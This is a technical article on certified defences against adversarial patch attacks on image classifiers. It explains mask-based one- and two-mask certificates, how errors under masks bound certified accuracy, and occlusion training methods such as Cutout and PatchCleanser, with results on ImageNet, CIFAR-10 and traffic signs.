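# Training Image Classifiers to Agree on Occluded Images for Certified Patch Detection

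## Patch attacks and detection by blanking out parts of the image

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial patch is a small contiguous region of that picture that an attacker fills with whatever pixel values push the classifier towards a wrong label. Older adversarial attacks change every pixel by an amount too small to see, which is hard to do to a real scene, whereas a patch can simply be printed and glued on. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a 2023 survey by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, gives the standard example of stickers on a stop sign that make a car's vision system read it as a speed limit sign. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) adds the example of face authentication, which an attacker can get past by holding a specially made object in front of the camera.

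### The attacker, and why a guarantee is worth having

Most work on provable defences assumes an attacker who knows everything about the defence, including the network's weights, and can fill one square patch, placed anywhere in the image, with any pixel values. The defender knows only an upper bound on the patch's size. *CertMask* (2025) makes the same assumptions. The patch is usually 32×32 pixels on 224×224 images, about 2% of the area, and 5×5 on 32×32 images, or 2.4%.

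Slightly larger squares can fool an undefended network. In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) attacked a classifier of handwritten digits by trying every patch position on each 28×28 image. A 6×6 patch produced their target label on 45% of the images, and an 8×8 patch did so on 80%.

The first defences looked for signs of a patch and tried to remove or smooth it. *PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) recounts that these defences failed against adaptive attackers, who design the patch with the defence in mind. *ViP* (Li, Zhang and Xie) reports that defences with roughly 70% accuracy under attack on ImageNet fell to about 50% once the attacker knew of the preprocessing step. Newer defences of this kind have had mixed results. *IAP* (2025) describes hard-to-see patches that got past all six defences tested, with high success rates. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch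 Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which concerns networks that locate objects in a scene, found that adaptive attacks substantially bypass existing defences, though a few held up fairly well. Surviving current attacks is little evidence that a defence will survive future ones. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every patch in the threat model, including patches nobody has thought of yet.

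Certified detection guarantees that a patch either fails to change the answer or triggers an alarm, while certified recovery guarantees the correct label despite the patch. Detection is easier and is useful when there is a sensible way to respond to an alarm. Xiang and Mittal give the example of a car that hands control back to the driver. However, an attacker can trigger the alarm at will. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) object in *PatchCleanser* that this compromises a fully driverless car, which has nobody to hand control to.

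### The one-mask rule

A defender who knew where the patch was could paint a grey square over it and classify the rest of the image. Since the location is unknown, McCoyd and colleagues covered every location in turn. The simplest version of their rule is as follows.

1. Fix a covering mask set, that is, a set of masks (regions to blank out) such that any patch of the assumed size lies wholly inside at least one of them.
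2. For each mask, blank out that region in a fresh copy of the image and run the base classifier, the ordinary image classifier underneath the defence, on the copy. The results are the one-mask predictions.
3. If all the one-mask predictions are the same label, return that label.
4. Otherwise raise an alarm.

In the original, slightly looser version, McCoyd and colleagues slid a 7×7 square over the image one pixel at a time, so that nine neighbouring positions each hid a 5×5 patch completely. They raised an alarm only if two different labels were each predicted at every position in some 3×3 block.

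Sliding a mask one pixel at a time takes a lot of computation on large images, and Xiang and colleagues give a recipe for covering every patch position with fewer masks. For an image side of n pixels, a patch of width p, and k masks along that side, the masks are spaced s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ pixels apart and are each m = p + s − 1 pixels wide. Each mask fully covers any patch that starts within its first s pixels, and the next mask starts s pixels later, so every patch falls entirely inside at least one mask. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel side with six masks, the spacing is 33 and the width is 64. Doing this along both sides yields 36 masks of 64×64 pixels, each blanking about 8% of the image, or four times the area of the patch. Using fewer masks would take less computation, but each would blank a larger area, which makes classification harder.

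To prove the guarantee, let x be a clean image with true label y, and suppose the base classifier predicts y on every masked copy of x. The attacker adds a patch to x, producing x′. Some mask in the set covers the whole patch, and because x and x′ differ only inside the patch, they are identical once that mask is applied. The classifier therefore predicts y on that copy of x′, whatever the patch contains. If all the other one-mask predictions on x′ are also y, the defence returns y. Otherwise it raises an alarm, so the attacker cannot cause an undetected error.

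A common variant compares each one-mask prediction with the prediction on the unmasked image. *MRCert* (2026) and *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) both give the detection rule in this form. The proof is almost the same. A harmful patch makes the unmasked prediction wrong, but the mask that covers the patch still yields y, so the two predictions disagree. On a clean image, the variants give different results only when all the masked copies get the same label and the unmasked image gets a different one. This is rare when the shared label is correct. Among 8,751 ImageNet images that their classifier had mislabelled, Zhou and colleagues found only one whose masked copies all got the right label.

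If the masked copies of a clean image all agree on a wrong label, a patch still cannot change that label without being detected, and some authors call such an image certified. Zhou and colleagues object that an attacker can keep the wrong label and go undetected, so they require a defense to detect every harmful patched version rather than every change of label. This dispute does not affect the most important figures here, because certified accuracy counts only images that the classifier gets right.

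### Networks, test images and measures

Two kinds of base classifier are common. A convolutional network, such as ResNet, slides small filters over the image in many successive layers, with later layers responding to larger areas. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares called tokens, typically 16×16 pixels, so a 224×224 image gives 196 tokens. Every token can draw information from every other through attention. With a transformer, the defence can drop tokens instead of blanking pixels, as Huang and colleagues do by stopping the other tokens from attending to them. The proof still holds as long as the dropped tokens contain the whole patch.

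ImageNet has 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. Researchers usually resize and crop the images to 224×224 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 32×32 pixels in 10 classes. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has photographs of road signs in 43 classes, including 12,630 test images.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unattacked images. Papers differ on whether a false alarm, meaning an alarm on an unattacked image, counts as an error in clean accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are classified correctly and have the guarantee. Checking the guarantee requires the true label, so researchers can measure certified accuracy only on labelled test sets. It estimates how much protection a deployed system would have, but it does not show whether any particular new image is protected.

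Under the plain one-mask rule, certified accuracy equals clean accuracy if alarms count as errors, because both require every one-mask prediction on the clean image to be correct. Zhou and colleagues used a masked autoencoder (MAE), a vision transformer pretrained to reconstruct images from which most tokens were removed, as their base classifier. It labelled 82.5% of ImageNet images correctly, ignoring alarms. Certified accuracy for one-mask detection of a 32×32 patch was 69.3%. The 13.2-point difference comes from correctly labelled images that set off a false alarm, which make up 16.0% of all correctly labelled images.

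Comparing clean accuracy across papers can easily be misleading because some figures leave out false alarms. In their survey, Xiang and colleagues call the clean accuracy reported in ViP and two other works flawed for this reason. For ViP, Li and colleagues report 83.7% clean accuracy and 74.6% certified accuracy for one-mask detection of patches up to 33 pixels wide on ImageNet. If false alarms counted as errors, the clean accuracy would also be 74.6%.

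### The stricter two-mask test

PatchCleanser aims at certified recovery, so it must always return a label, never an alarm. It starts with the one-mask predictions and returns their label if they all agree. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose prediction differs from the majority, keeps that mask in place, and adds each mask in the set in turn. If all these two-mask predictions match the original one-mask prediction, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it discards that prediction and moves to the next one. If no prediction passes this test, it returns the majority label.

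The certificate requires the base classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Writing f for the classifier, M for the mask set and ⊙ for the application of a mask, the condition is

f(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for all m₀ and m₁ in M.

This is enough because a wrong label can never pass the second round. A first mask that leads to a wrong label cannot have covered the patch, so some second mask will cover it, and that pair gives y and breaks the agreement. If the first mask does cover the patch, the result is a clean image with one mask on it, so every second mask gives y and the correct label passes. The correct label is therefore returned either because it passes the second round or because it is the majority.

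The condition allows m₀ and m₁ to be the same mask. Blanking a region twice has the same effect as blanking it once, so pairing a mask with itself gives the one-mask prediction for that mask. With 36 masks there are 630 pairs of different masks and 36 self-pairs, 666 in all, as Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) count them in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. The 36 self-pairs are the one-mask test, so an image that passes the two-mask test also passes the one-mask test with the same mask set. Certified accuracy measured with two masks is therefore a lower bound on the one-mask figure. The bound holds only for the same mask set, so a two-mask result with small masks gives no such bound for a one-mask defence that uses larger ones.

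Xiang and colleagues ran both kinds of defence on ImageNet against a 2% patch, using the same masks and a vision transformer. Certified accuracy was 62.1% for recovery under the two-mask test and up to 74.3% for detection under the one-mask test. Clean accuracy is the share of clean images that the defended model labels correctly, so an alarm on a clean image counts as an error. The detection defence can be set to raise fewer alarms, but this lowers its certified accuracy. When it was set to match PatchCleanser's clean accuracy of about 84%, its certified accuracy fell to around 60%, close to that of recovery.

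Both proofs rely on the covering property, which depends on the assumed patch size. If the real patch is larger than assumed, there may be no mask that covers it, and the guarantee no longer holds. Assuming too large a patch keeps the guarantee valid but lowers certified accuracy. In the PatchCleanser experiments, certified accuracy on ImageNet under the two-mask test fell from 62.1% for a 32×32 patch to 46.1% for 64×64 and 20.5% for 112×112. The guarantee can also extend to patches of different shapes if the masks cover them all. Six mask shapes are enough to cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image. Under the two-mask test, this wider guarantee held for 49.8% of a sample of 500 ImageNet images, compared with 68.2% for a 1% square.

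### Any classifier, but not equally many images

Both proofs assume only that the base classifier always gives the same label to the same image, so they hold for a convolutional network, a transformer or an inaccurate classifier. The choice of classifier affects how many images meet the condition, and a wrong label under just one of dozens of masks is enough for an image to fail it.

The part of a traffic sign that matters is small and sits in the middle, so a single mask can hide it. Saxena and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on GTSRB in the normal way and blanked out one region at a time. Its error was about 3% with masks at the border, but between 50% and 59% with each of the four masks over the centre. With the digits hidden, a limit of 30 looks like a limit of 80, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test could be certified. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50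 twice, once normally and once on images with pairs of the defence's own masks applied. They tested both versions with the same masks, defence and proof on 2,000 images, against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Certified accuracy under the two-mask test was 4.8% with normal training and 60.0% with masked training.

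## Why every masked prediction must agree, and how errors add up

One wrong masked prediction is enough to break the guarantee, because the attacker chooses where the patch goes. Huang and colleagues found an ImageNet photograph of a mud turtle on which this happened. On the clean photograph, 69 of the classifier's 122 predictions were "mud turtle" and 53 were "terrapin", so the defence raised an alarm. With a patch added, all 122 were "terrapin", so the defence raised no alarm even though the label was wrong. The patch cannot affect the prediction under a mask that covers it, so that prediction must already have been "terrapin" on the clean photograph, and the attacker only had to make the others match it.

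If the classifier gives a wrong answer under even one mask, the proof no longer covers the image. An attack may still fail, because the attacker has to push every other prediction to the same wrong label.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Researchers often describe the aim of training as high accuracy on masked images, and *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) does so for the two-mask test. At least four different properties fit that description, and the certificate needs only one of them.

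Average accuracy under occlusion is the share of correct predictions over all images and masks. It can be high even when an image's masked predictions don't all agree. For example, a classifier that is wrong on every image under exactly one of 36 masks has an average accuracy of 97.2%, yet the defence raises an alarm on every image.

Agreement means that all the masked predictions for an image are the same label. *CrossCert* (2024) calls such a set of masked copies "self-consistent". The shared label can be wrong. For example, if a classifier gives every image the same label, its predictions agree on all of them. Real classifiers also agree on wrong labels fairly often. Huang and colleagues ran one-mask detection on ImageNet against a 2% patch, using a vision transformer with no occlusion training. The predictions agreed on 73.5% of the images, but the shared label was correct on 67.2%.

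Correct agreement, the condition in the proof, means that every masked prediction is the true label. The classifier's output probabilities can still change. For example, a classifier meets the condition if it gives the true class 95% on the whole image and 30% under every mask, with no other class ever above 10%, because it still predicts the true label every time.

This classifier's output probabilities are sensitive to masking, but insensitivity would not guarantee agreement either. If the two leading classes are at 46% and 45%, a shift of one point in each can swap them. Suppose the true class leads every other class by at least Δ on the unmasked image, and no mask changes any class's probability by more than δ. Then the lead under any mask is at least Δ − 2δ, so every masked prediction is correct whenever δ < Δ/2. Training that pulls the masked outputs towards the unmasked ones therefore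 helps certify an image only until its shifts fall below half its lead.

### Why better agreement raises two figures at once

Under the strict rule, where any disagreement raises an alarm, clean accuracy with alarms counted as errors equals certified accuracy. The equality also holds for the variant that compares the masked predictions with the unmasked one, f(x). On a clean image x with true label y, that defence answers correctly without an alarm exactly when

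f(x) = y and f(x ⊙ mᵢ) = f(x) for every mask mᵢ.

Together, these conditions require the masked predictions to agree on the correct label and the unmasked prediction to be correct too. Certified accuracy counts the same images, so each extra image that training brings to this state raises both figures by one image. Defences that tolerate some disagreement lose this equality but raise fewer false alarms.

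Clean accuracy that ignores alarms can change independently of agreement and certified accuracy. Huang and colleagues report it as 81.8% in the experiment above, along with the agreement and certified figures already given. The other values in the table come from subtracting these figures.

| Share of ImageNet images (one-mask detection, 2% patch) | No alarm | Alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked prediction correct | 67.2% | 14.6% | 81.8% |
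| Unmasked prediction wrong | 6.3% | 11.9% | 18.2% |
| Total | 73.5% | 26.5% | 100% |

Occlusion training should fix the 14.6% of images that the classifier already recognises and fails on only under some masks. The classifier mislabels the 11.9%, so an alarm on those images is a useful warning. Training it to agree on the wrong label would remove that warning and raise agreement without raising certified accuracy, which requires the shared label to be correct.

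### From the error under each mask to certified accuracy

Let eᵢ be the classifier's error rate on test images with mask i applied. Under the plain one-mask rule, an image counts towards certified accuracy C if the classifier labels it correctly under all k masks.

The images that fail somewhere include all those that fail under the worst mask, so their share is at least max eᵢ. It is also at most the sum of the eᵢ, because adding up the error rates counts each failing image at least once. Hence

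1 − Σ eᵢ ≤ C ≤ 1 − max eᵢ.

If a classifier has a 2% error rate under each of 36 masks, its certified accuracy is at least 1 − 36 × 0.02 = 28% and at most 98%. If errors under different masks were independent, it would be 0.98³⁶, or about 48%. The defence could therefore be excellent or poor even though the classifier is 98% accurate under every mask.

What decides the matter is how far the errors fall on the same images. Let n be the average number of masks that an image fails under, taken only over images that fail under at least one. Adding up the error rates counts each failing image n times on average, so

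1 − C = (Σ eᵢ) / n.

In the example, the sum is 0.72. Certified accuracy is 28% if each failing image fails under only one mask (n = 1), 64% if n is 2, 88% if n is 6, and 98% if the same images fail under all 36 masks.

In practice, errors under different masks overlap heavily. For a 2% patch, Huang and colleagues' method uses 144 masks. With no mask, their classifier was wrong on 18.2% of ImageNet images. If its error under each mask were also 18.2% and the errors were independent, certified accuracy would be practically zero. The measured certified accuracy was 67.2%, much closer to the 81.8% that would result if the classifier failed on the same images under every mask. The overlap is expected, since a classifier that cannot recognise a whole image will usually get it wrong under most masks too.

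The more troublesome errors are the 14.6% of images that the classifier recognises whole but not under every mask. If each of these images failed under only one mask, the average mask would cause errors on just 0.1% of the test images. If some failed under several masks, the average loss per mask would be larger, but it could still be hard to notice in a test of average accuracy under occlusion.

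To guarantee a certified accuracy of 90% from the lower bound alone, the average error must be no more than 0.28% with 36 masks, and no more than 0.015% with the 666 combinations of the two-mask test. The 0.015% limit overstates the difficulty, because many combinations share a mask and their errors overlap, but it shows that even a low average error may not guarantee high certified accuracy.

### One bad mask position

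Now suppose that 35 masks have an error of 1% and the remaining one has an error of 30%. The average error is 1.8%, slightly better than in the first example, but certified accuracy can no longer exceed 70%, even if the other 35 masks had no errors. If errors were independent, the two classifiers would have about the same certified accuracy, 49% here and 48% in the first example. The more the errors overlap, the more the worst mask matters compared with the average, and the ImageNet figures suggest that they overlap heavily. On traffic signs, the worst mask is probably the one over the centre, where it can hide the digits or symbol that tell one sign from another.

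Training normally minimises average loss over the training examples, but a classifier with a lower average error on masked images can have a lower certified accuracy. For example, a classifier that is wrong on every image under one of 36 masks has an average error of 2.8% and a certified accuracy of zero. One that is wrong under all 36 masks on a tenth of the images, and right on the rest, has an average error of 10% and a certified accuracy of 90%.

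*Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM* (2023) gives a theoretical example of the same kind of failure. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the classifier with the lowest average error on the training data. The paper shows that plain ERM on a dataset enlarged with perturbed copies, such as two-masked images, can fail when no available classifier is right on all of them. If a perfect classifier were available, the problem would disappear on the training data, because zero average error means no error under any mask.

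### Evidence that a mask hides completely

Some errors under a mask are not the classifier's fault. Once a mask is in place, the classifier can give only one label to whatever remains visible, and the best it can do is name the class that is most probable given that remainder. So for every classifier, however trained,

eᵢ ≥ 1 − E[max over classes c of P(c | x ⊙ mᵢ)],

where E is the average over images. If a mask hides the digits on a sign, and signs for 30 and 80 are equally common and otherwise alike, the error on those signs is at least 50%. By the upper bound above, no more than half of them can then be certified.

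Part of this limit applies to every detection defence, whether or not it uses masks. If two photographs are identical except that one shows a 30 sign and the other an 80 sign, and the digits fit inside a patch, an attacker can turn the first photograph into the second. A defence certified on the first must answer "30" or raise an alarm on the second, so it cannot answer "80" even when the second is a clean photograph of an 80 sign.

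Masking defences lose somewhat more than this because their masks are larger squares than the patch and can hide more of the evidence.

The extra loss of accuracy can be very large. Li and colleagues extended certified detection to two patches, using a window large enough to cover both wherever they are. For two patches up to 81 pixels wide, the window covers 13×13 of the image's 14×14 tokens, or 86% of the image. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 4.8%, compared with 62.9% for a single patch of that size. Li and colleagues say accuracy is low because two big patches can cover most of the key information. But the patches can touch at most 37% of the tokens, so much of the loss probably comes from the size of the window.

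A mask can also add misleading evidence. Xiang and colleagues mention a classifier that recognises masks, where a blanked region could change the image's meaning. They suggest using coloured masks and training the classifier to tell them apart from real masks.

### How certified accuracy falls with object size

To test the effect of object size, Huang and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 pixels to sizes between 28×28 and 20×20, padded them back to 32×32, and measured one-mask detection of a patch covering 2.4% of the padded image. At 20×20, the patch's area equals 6.3% of the shrunken image's.

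| Picture size inside the 32×32 frame | Clean accuracy, ignoring alarms | Certified accuracy, one-mask detection |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (original) | 98.8% | 88.85% |
| 28 | 98.3% | 84.48% |
| 26 | 97.81% | 80.44% |
| 24 | 97.79% | 77.94% |
| 22 | 97.14% | 71.45% |
| 20 | 96.67% | 66.56% |

Clean accuracy fell by about 2 points and certified accuracy by 22. The classifier could still recognise the small images when nothing was hidden, so most of the drop in certified accuracy comes from the masks. Nearly all of it is due to false alarms. When the defence raised no alarm, its answer was right more than 99.6% of the time at every size, but the share of clean images that set off an alarm rose from about 11% to 33%. The paper's main comparison gives 84.1% rather than 88.85% for the same patch at full size, so the exact levels are somewhat uncertain, but the fall within this experiment is much larger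 than that difference.

Two recovery defences that combine evidence from small image regions did far worse in the same test. PatchGuard fell from 53.23% to 10.81%, and De-randomized Smoothing from 51.85% to 1.03%. Recovery is a harder goal, so the levels are not directly comparable, but the steeper fall suggests that leaving most of the picture visible in each copy helps.

Photographs with naturally small objects show a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues sorted ImageNet detection images by how much of the image the object's bounding box fills. In the fifth with the smallest objects, certified accuracy under the one-mask test was 51.0%. On the whole ImageNet validation set, the same method reached 67% to 69% against a 2% patch. This comparison is weaker than the CIFAR-10 one because photographs of small objects may be harder to classify even with nothing hidden. On PartImageNet, where the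 measure was the area of the object's largest part, the lowest fifth still reached 72.6%.

Object size is only a rough guide to how much of an image helps identify the object's class. Road signs fill most of the frame in GTSRB, but without occlusion training, Huang and colleagues certified only 40.9% of them against a 2% patch under the one-mask test, compared with 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images. Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet under the two-mask test generally rose with object size but varied greatly between classes. It was 100% for hamsters and 4% for the Appenzeller, a Swiss dog breed, and average object size did not fully explain this variation. Accuracy for the Appenzeller is probably low partly because ImageNet contains several similar Swiss breeds, so a mask that hides a few markings can make the breed ambiguous.

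### Context or shortcut

A classifier sometimes gives the right label when the object is hidden. It may be using legitimate context, such as open water, which makes a boat more likely than a bus. Or it may be using a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the class in the dataset but not in the world. The certificate is valid in both cases, since the proof requires only that the masked predictions be correct.

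Relying on legitimate context can also cause errors on clean images. Suppose the classifier predicts "boat" for any image of water with the middle masked. On a clean photograph of a duck on the same water, it will predict "boat" under the mask that covers the duck and "duck" under the others, so the defence will raise a false alarm. If the classifier relies on the water so heavily that it predicts "boat" even when the duck is visible, the predictions will agree and the defence will return the wrong label without any attack.

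There is little direct evidence about which cues classifiers use in this setting. Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of alarm-free answers overlapped between images with small and large objects in their ImageNet and PartImageNet tests, but not in their CIFAR-10 experiment, where they controlled object size themselves. They suggest that networks trained on ImageNet may rely on texture rather than shape, which they say can be a kind of overfitting. The overlap alone does not establish this explanation.

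Another of their experiments shows more clearly that an artificial cue can raise the share of images certified. They coloured handwritten digits, which are normally grey, using different colours for different digits. With De-randomized Smoothing, the share certified for recovery against a 5×5 patch rose from 52.84% to 86.03%. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding such cues could improve recovery defences, for instance by giving traffic signs more varied textures. That could work where sign makers control the cue. If the colours were an accident of how someone collected the data, the certified share would be just as high on the test set, but it would be a poor guide to results on digits in other colours.

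## Training on randomly occluded images

The simplest way to make a classifier keep its answer under a mask is to train it on masked images. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For an image x with true label y this is −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to the true label. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it nears 0. Occlusion training blanks out a random region of each image first and leaves the label unchanged. The network then minimises the average, over training images and random masks m, of

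−log p(y | x ⊙ m).

Each image still goes through the network once per pass over the data, so the extra cost is very small.

A network trained only on whole images can rely on a single cue, such as a dog's face, because the cue is always there. If the face is missing from a quarter of the training copies, the network can lower its loss by also learning the legs and coat. But a lower average loss does not guarantee higher certified accuracy, and no training can recover evidence that a mask hides completely. Training can also lower the loss by raising confidence on masked images that the network already classifies correctly, which does not improve the certificate. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much certified accuracy improves.

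### Cutout

The usual form of occlusion training comes from work on ordinary accuracy. In *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, DeVries and Taylor (2017) wanted to stop convolutional networks from overfitting. Each time they trained on an image, they centred a square of fixed size on a random pixel and set the square's pixels to zero. This cut the test error of an 18-layer ResNet from 4.72% to 3.99% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.46% to 21.96% on CIFAR-100. The gain was larger on STL-10, a set of 96×96 photographs with only 5,000 training images, where a different network's error fell from 14.21% to 12.74%.

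As the square grew, accuracy rose, then fell, and eventually dropped below that of a network trained without Cutout. The best square was 16×16 pixels on CIFAR-10, a quarter of the image, but only 8×8 on CIFAR-100. DeVries and Taylor attribute this difference to CIFAR-100's many similar classes, which are told apart by small details that the surrounding context can't easily replace.

They also found it critical to let the square extend past the edge of the image, so that some training images stayed mostly visible. Keeping the square fully inside the image but applying it to only half of the images worked about as well. An earlier version of the method placed the square over the regions that had activated the network most strongly, and it did no better than random placement.

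These are all error rates on whole images, so they are only indirect evidence of occlusion tolerance. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017), which presents a similar method, tests this directly. With half of each CIFAR-10 test image covered, a normally trained network had an error of 75.04%, and one trained with random erasing had an error of 56.36%. This test is much harsher than a certificate requires, because half an image is about six times the area that one 64×64 mask blanks on ImageNet.

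The same paper has evidence that it matters to blank one solid block rather than scattered pixels. Adding random noise to roughly as many pixels raised the ordinary error from 5.17% to 6.52%, whereas erasing a block lowered it to 4.31%. DeVries and Taylor make a related point about dropout, which switches off random units during training. They argue that neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so dropping scattered ones removes little of it.

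### How Minority Reports trained its classifier

McCoyd and colleagues' detection defence included occlusion training from the start. They blanked one randomly placed square in every training image and marked its location in an extra input channel, with a 0 for each blanked pixel and a 1 for each visible one. Special convolutions used this channel to discount the missing pixels. The channel lets a network distinguish a grey mask from a grey object. The guarantee still holds because the channel depends only on where the defender puts the mask, so it is the same for a clean image and an attacked one.

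McCoyd and colleagues also reported that the defence became "extremely ineffective" without the occlusion training, though they gave no figures. For whole images, they averaged accuracy over four runs. The training left accuracy at 92.5% on CIFAR-10, lowered it from 94.1% to 93.8% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and raised it from 99.58% to 99.63% on handwritten digits. These differences are within the variation between runs.

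With the alarm threshold set to certify as many images as possible, the defence certified detection of a 5×5 patch on 77.6% of CIFAR-10 images. Its clean accuracy, counting alarms as errors, was 78.8%, almost 14 points below the classifier's accuracy on whole images. The classifier therefore still failed on many images under some masks, even though it had trained only on masked images.

### PatchCleanser's recipe

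Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, continuing their training briefly on the data of interest. For the smaller datasets, this took ten passes over the training images. They blanked two 128×128 squares at random positions in each 224×224 training image. A square that lies fully inside the image covers about a third of it, while each 64×64 mask that the defence uses against a 2% patch covers 8%. The researchers describe the blanking as optional because the proof holds for any classifier.

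They ran the whole defence with and without this training on six datasets, using ResNet, a vision transformer and ResMLP. ResMLP takes in image squares like a transformer but mixes them with fixed weights instead of attention. The table gives certified accuracy for recovery under the two-mask test, first without Cutout and then with it. ImageNette is a 10-class subset of ImageNet, Flowers-102 has photographs of 102 kinds of flower, and SVHN has photographs of house numbers, each cropped around one digit.

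| Dataset and patch size | ResNet | Vision transformer | ResMLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2% | 41.6% → 53.0% | 59.4% → 62.1% | 53.1% → 53.8% |
| ImageNette, 2% | 88.1% → 94.4% | 94.2% → 96.4% | 91.3% → 95.3% |
| Flowers-102, 2% | 61.0% → 84.8% | 96.3% → 98.0% | 60.3% → 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 39.4% → 78.8% | 77.5% → 89.1% | 62.0% → 78.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 2.4% | 18.8% → 53.6% | 54.2% → 69.2% | 32.6% → 50.6% |
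| SVHN, 2.4% | 0.9% → 65.3% | 18.4% → 71.7% | 8.8% → 57.0% |

Certified accuracy rose in all 18 comparisons. The largest gains were on SVHN, where a single mask can hide most of the digit. On ImageNet, ResNet gained 11.4 points, but the vision transformer gained only 2.7 and ResMLP 0.7. Xiang and colleagues partly attribute these two small gains to the difficulty of training on ImageNet.

Clean accuracy, which here does not take alarms into account, also rose in 16 of the 18 comparisons, by as much as 3.5 points for ResNet on CIFAR-10. It did not change for the vision transformer on Flowers-102 and fell by 0.2 points for ResMLP on ImageNet.

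These figures are only lower bounds on one-mask certified accuracy, so they don't show how much a one-mask detection defence would gain from Cutout training. With the same masks, ResNet's one-mask certified accuracy on SVHN would be at least 65.3% with Cutout training and at least 0.9% without it, though the second figure could be far higher. The gain could therefore be larger or smaller than the 64 points in the table.

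The recipe is still in use. *CertMask*, a defence from 2025 with a different way of placing masks, uses networks fine-tuned with PatchCleanser's Cutout.

### Choosing the training masks

An obvious refinement is to train on the masks that the defence will apply. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* tested this by comparing PatchCleanser's freely placed squares with random pairs of the defence's masks. The pairs came from two covering sets for a 3% patch, one of nine 100×100 masks and one of thirty-six 69×69 masks. The paper measured certified accuracy using the two-mask test with the 36 smaller masks.

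On ImageNet, ResNet reached 50.9% with freely placed squares and 50.3% with the defence's own masks. The figures were 58.1% and 58.3% for a vision transformer, and 55.0% and 54.5% for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. The differences on CIFAR-10 were also below one point.

Differences this small mean little, because repeating the same recipe can change the result by more. When these researchers ran PatchCleanser's recipe with ResNet on SVHN, they certified 55.5% of images, while Xiang and colleagues had reported 65.3% with the same patch size, number of masks and test.

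The size of the training masks mattered more than whether they matched the defence's masks. In another experiment, the researchers trained ResNet on pairs from only one of the two sets and again certified with the 36 smaller masks.

| Two-mask certified accuracy, 36 masks of 69×69 | Trained on 100×100 masks | Trained on 69×69 masks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 3% patch | 49.1% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch | 77.4% | 73.8% |
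| CIFAR-100, 2.4% patch | 52.0% | 48.9% |
| SVHN, 2.4% patch | 55.7% | 50.4% |

Training on the exact masks used for certification did no better than training on larger ones, and was 3 to 5 points worse on three of the four datasets. This is probably because each 100×100 mask contains four of the 69×69 masks, so a network trained on the larger masks learns to classify images with more of their area hidden. Larger masks must stop helping at some size, since squares that were too large reduced ordinary accuracy in DeVries and Taylor's tests.

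McCoyd and colleagues trained on images with one occluding square because their defence applies one mask at a time, and PatchCleanser trains with two because its certificate covers pairs of masks. None of these studies compares training on one square with training on two for a one-mask certificate. Two squares hide more of the image, which generally seems to help, but it is unclear whether a single larger square would help as much.

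PatchCleanser's training squares can be centred on any pixel and hang over the edge of the image, so they hide central pixels more often than pixels near the edge. At least one of the two squares covers a pixel in the middle of the image in about 55% of training images, and a corner pixel in about 16%. Together, the two squares hide about 42% of the image on average, while two of the defence's 64×64 masks hide at most 16%.

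DeVries and Taylor found that accuracy on whole images is better when some training images stay mostly visible. A defence that uses the plain one-mask rule never classifies a whole image, so it has less reason to keep unmasked images in training. The variant that compares masked predictions with the unmasked one needs the classifier to be right on whole images, but McCoyd and colleagues masked every training image and lost almost no accuracy on whole ones.

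In ordinary training, the blanked region can be any colour. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* tried random values, the average colour, black, and white. In a masking defence, it makes sense to train with the colour that the defence will use, because the certificate depends on the classifier's predictions for images masked with that colour.

### Penalising disagreement

Occlusion training teaches the network the right answer for each masked copy separately. An alternative is to penalise the network directly when its output changes under a mask. For a masked image the loss would be

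−log p(y | x ⊙ m) + λ · KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x ⊙ m) ).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_c p(c | x) log [ p(c | x) / p(c | x ⊙ m) ], where c ranges over the classes. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Researchers have used this kind of penalty against attacks that change every pixel slightly, where the defence averages predictions over copies of the image with random noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes a version by Jeong and Shin. Their loss averages the network's outputs on two noisy copies of each image and adds a KL term that pulls each output towards the average. A further term penalises an uncertain average, which discourages the network from making the same uncertain prediction everywhere.

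The reason to try this with masks is that it targets the shifts in probability that cause disagreement. As the previous section showed, an image is safe once every shift is smaller than half the true class's lead. The penalty also needs no labels, so it could use unlabelled images.

On the other hand, the penalty pulls the masked predictions towards whatever the network predicts on the whole image, including its mistakes. On an image that the network mislabels, the masked predictions would then agree on the wrong label instead of raising a useful alarm. Unless training holds the whole-image output fixed, the penalty also pulls that output towards the masked predictions. The network could then reduce the penalty by becoming less sure about whole images, which would shrink the lead that the masked predictions depend on. A limited literature search found no test of such a penalty with a patch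 certificate, so its value for these defences is unknown.

### Training on the defence's own masks for traffic signs

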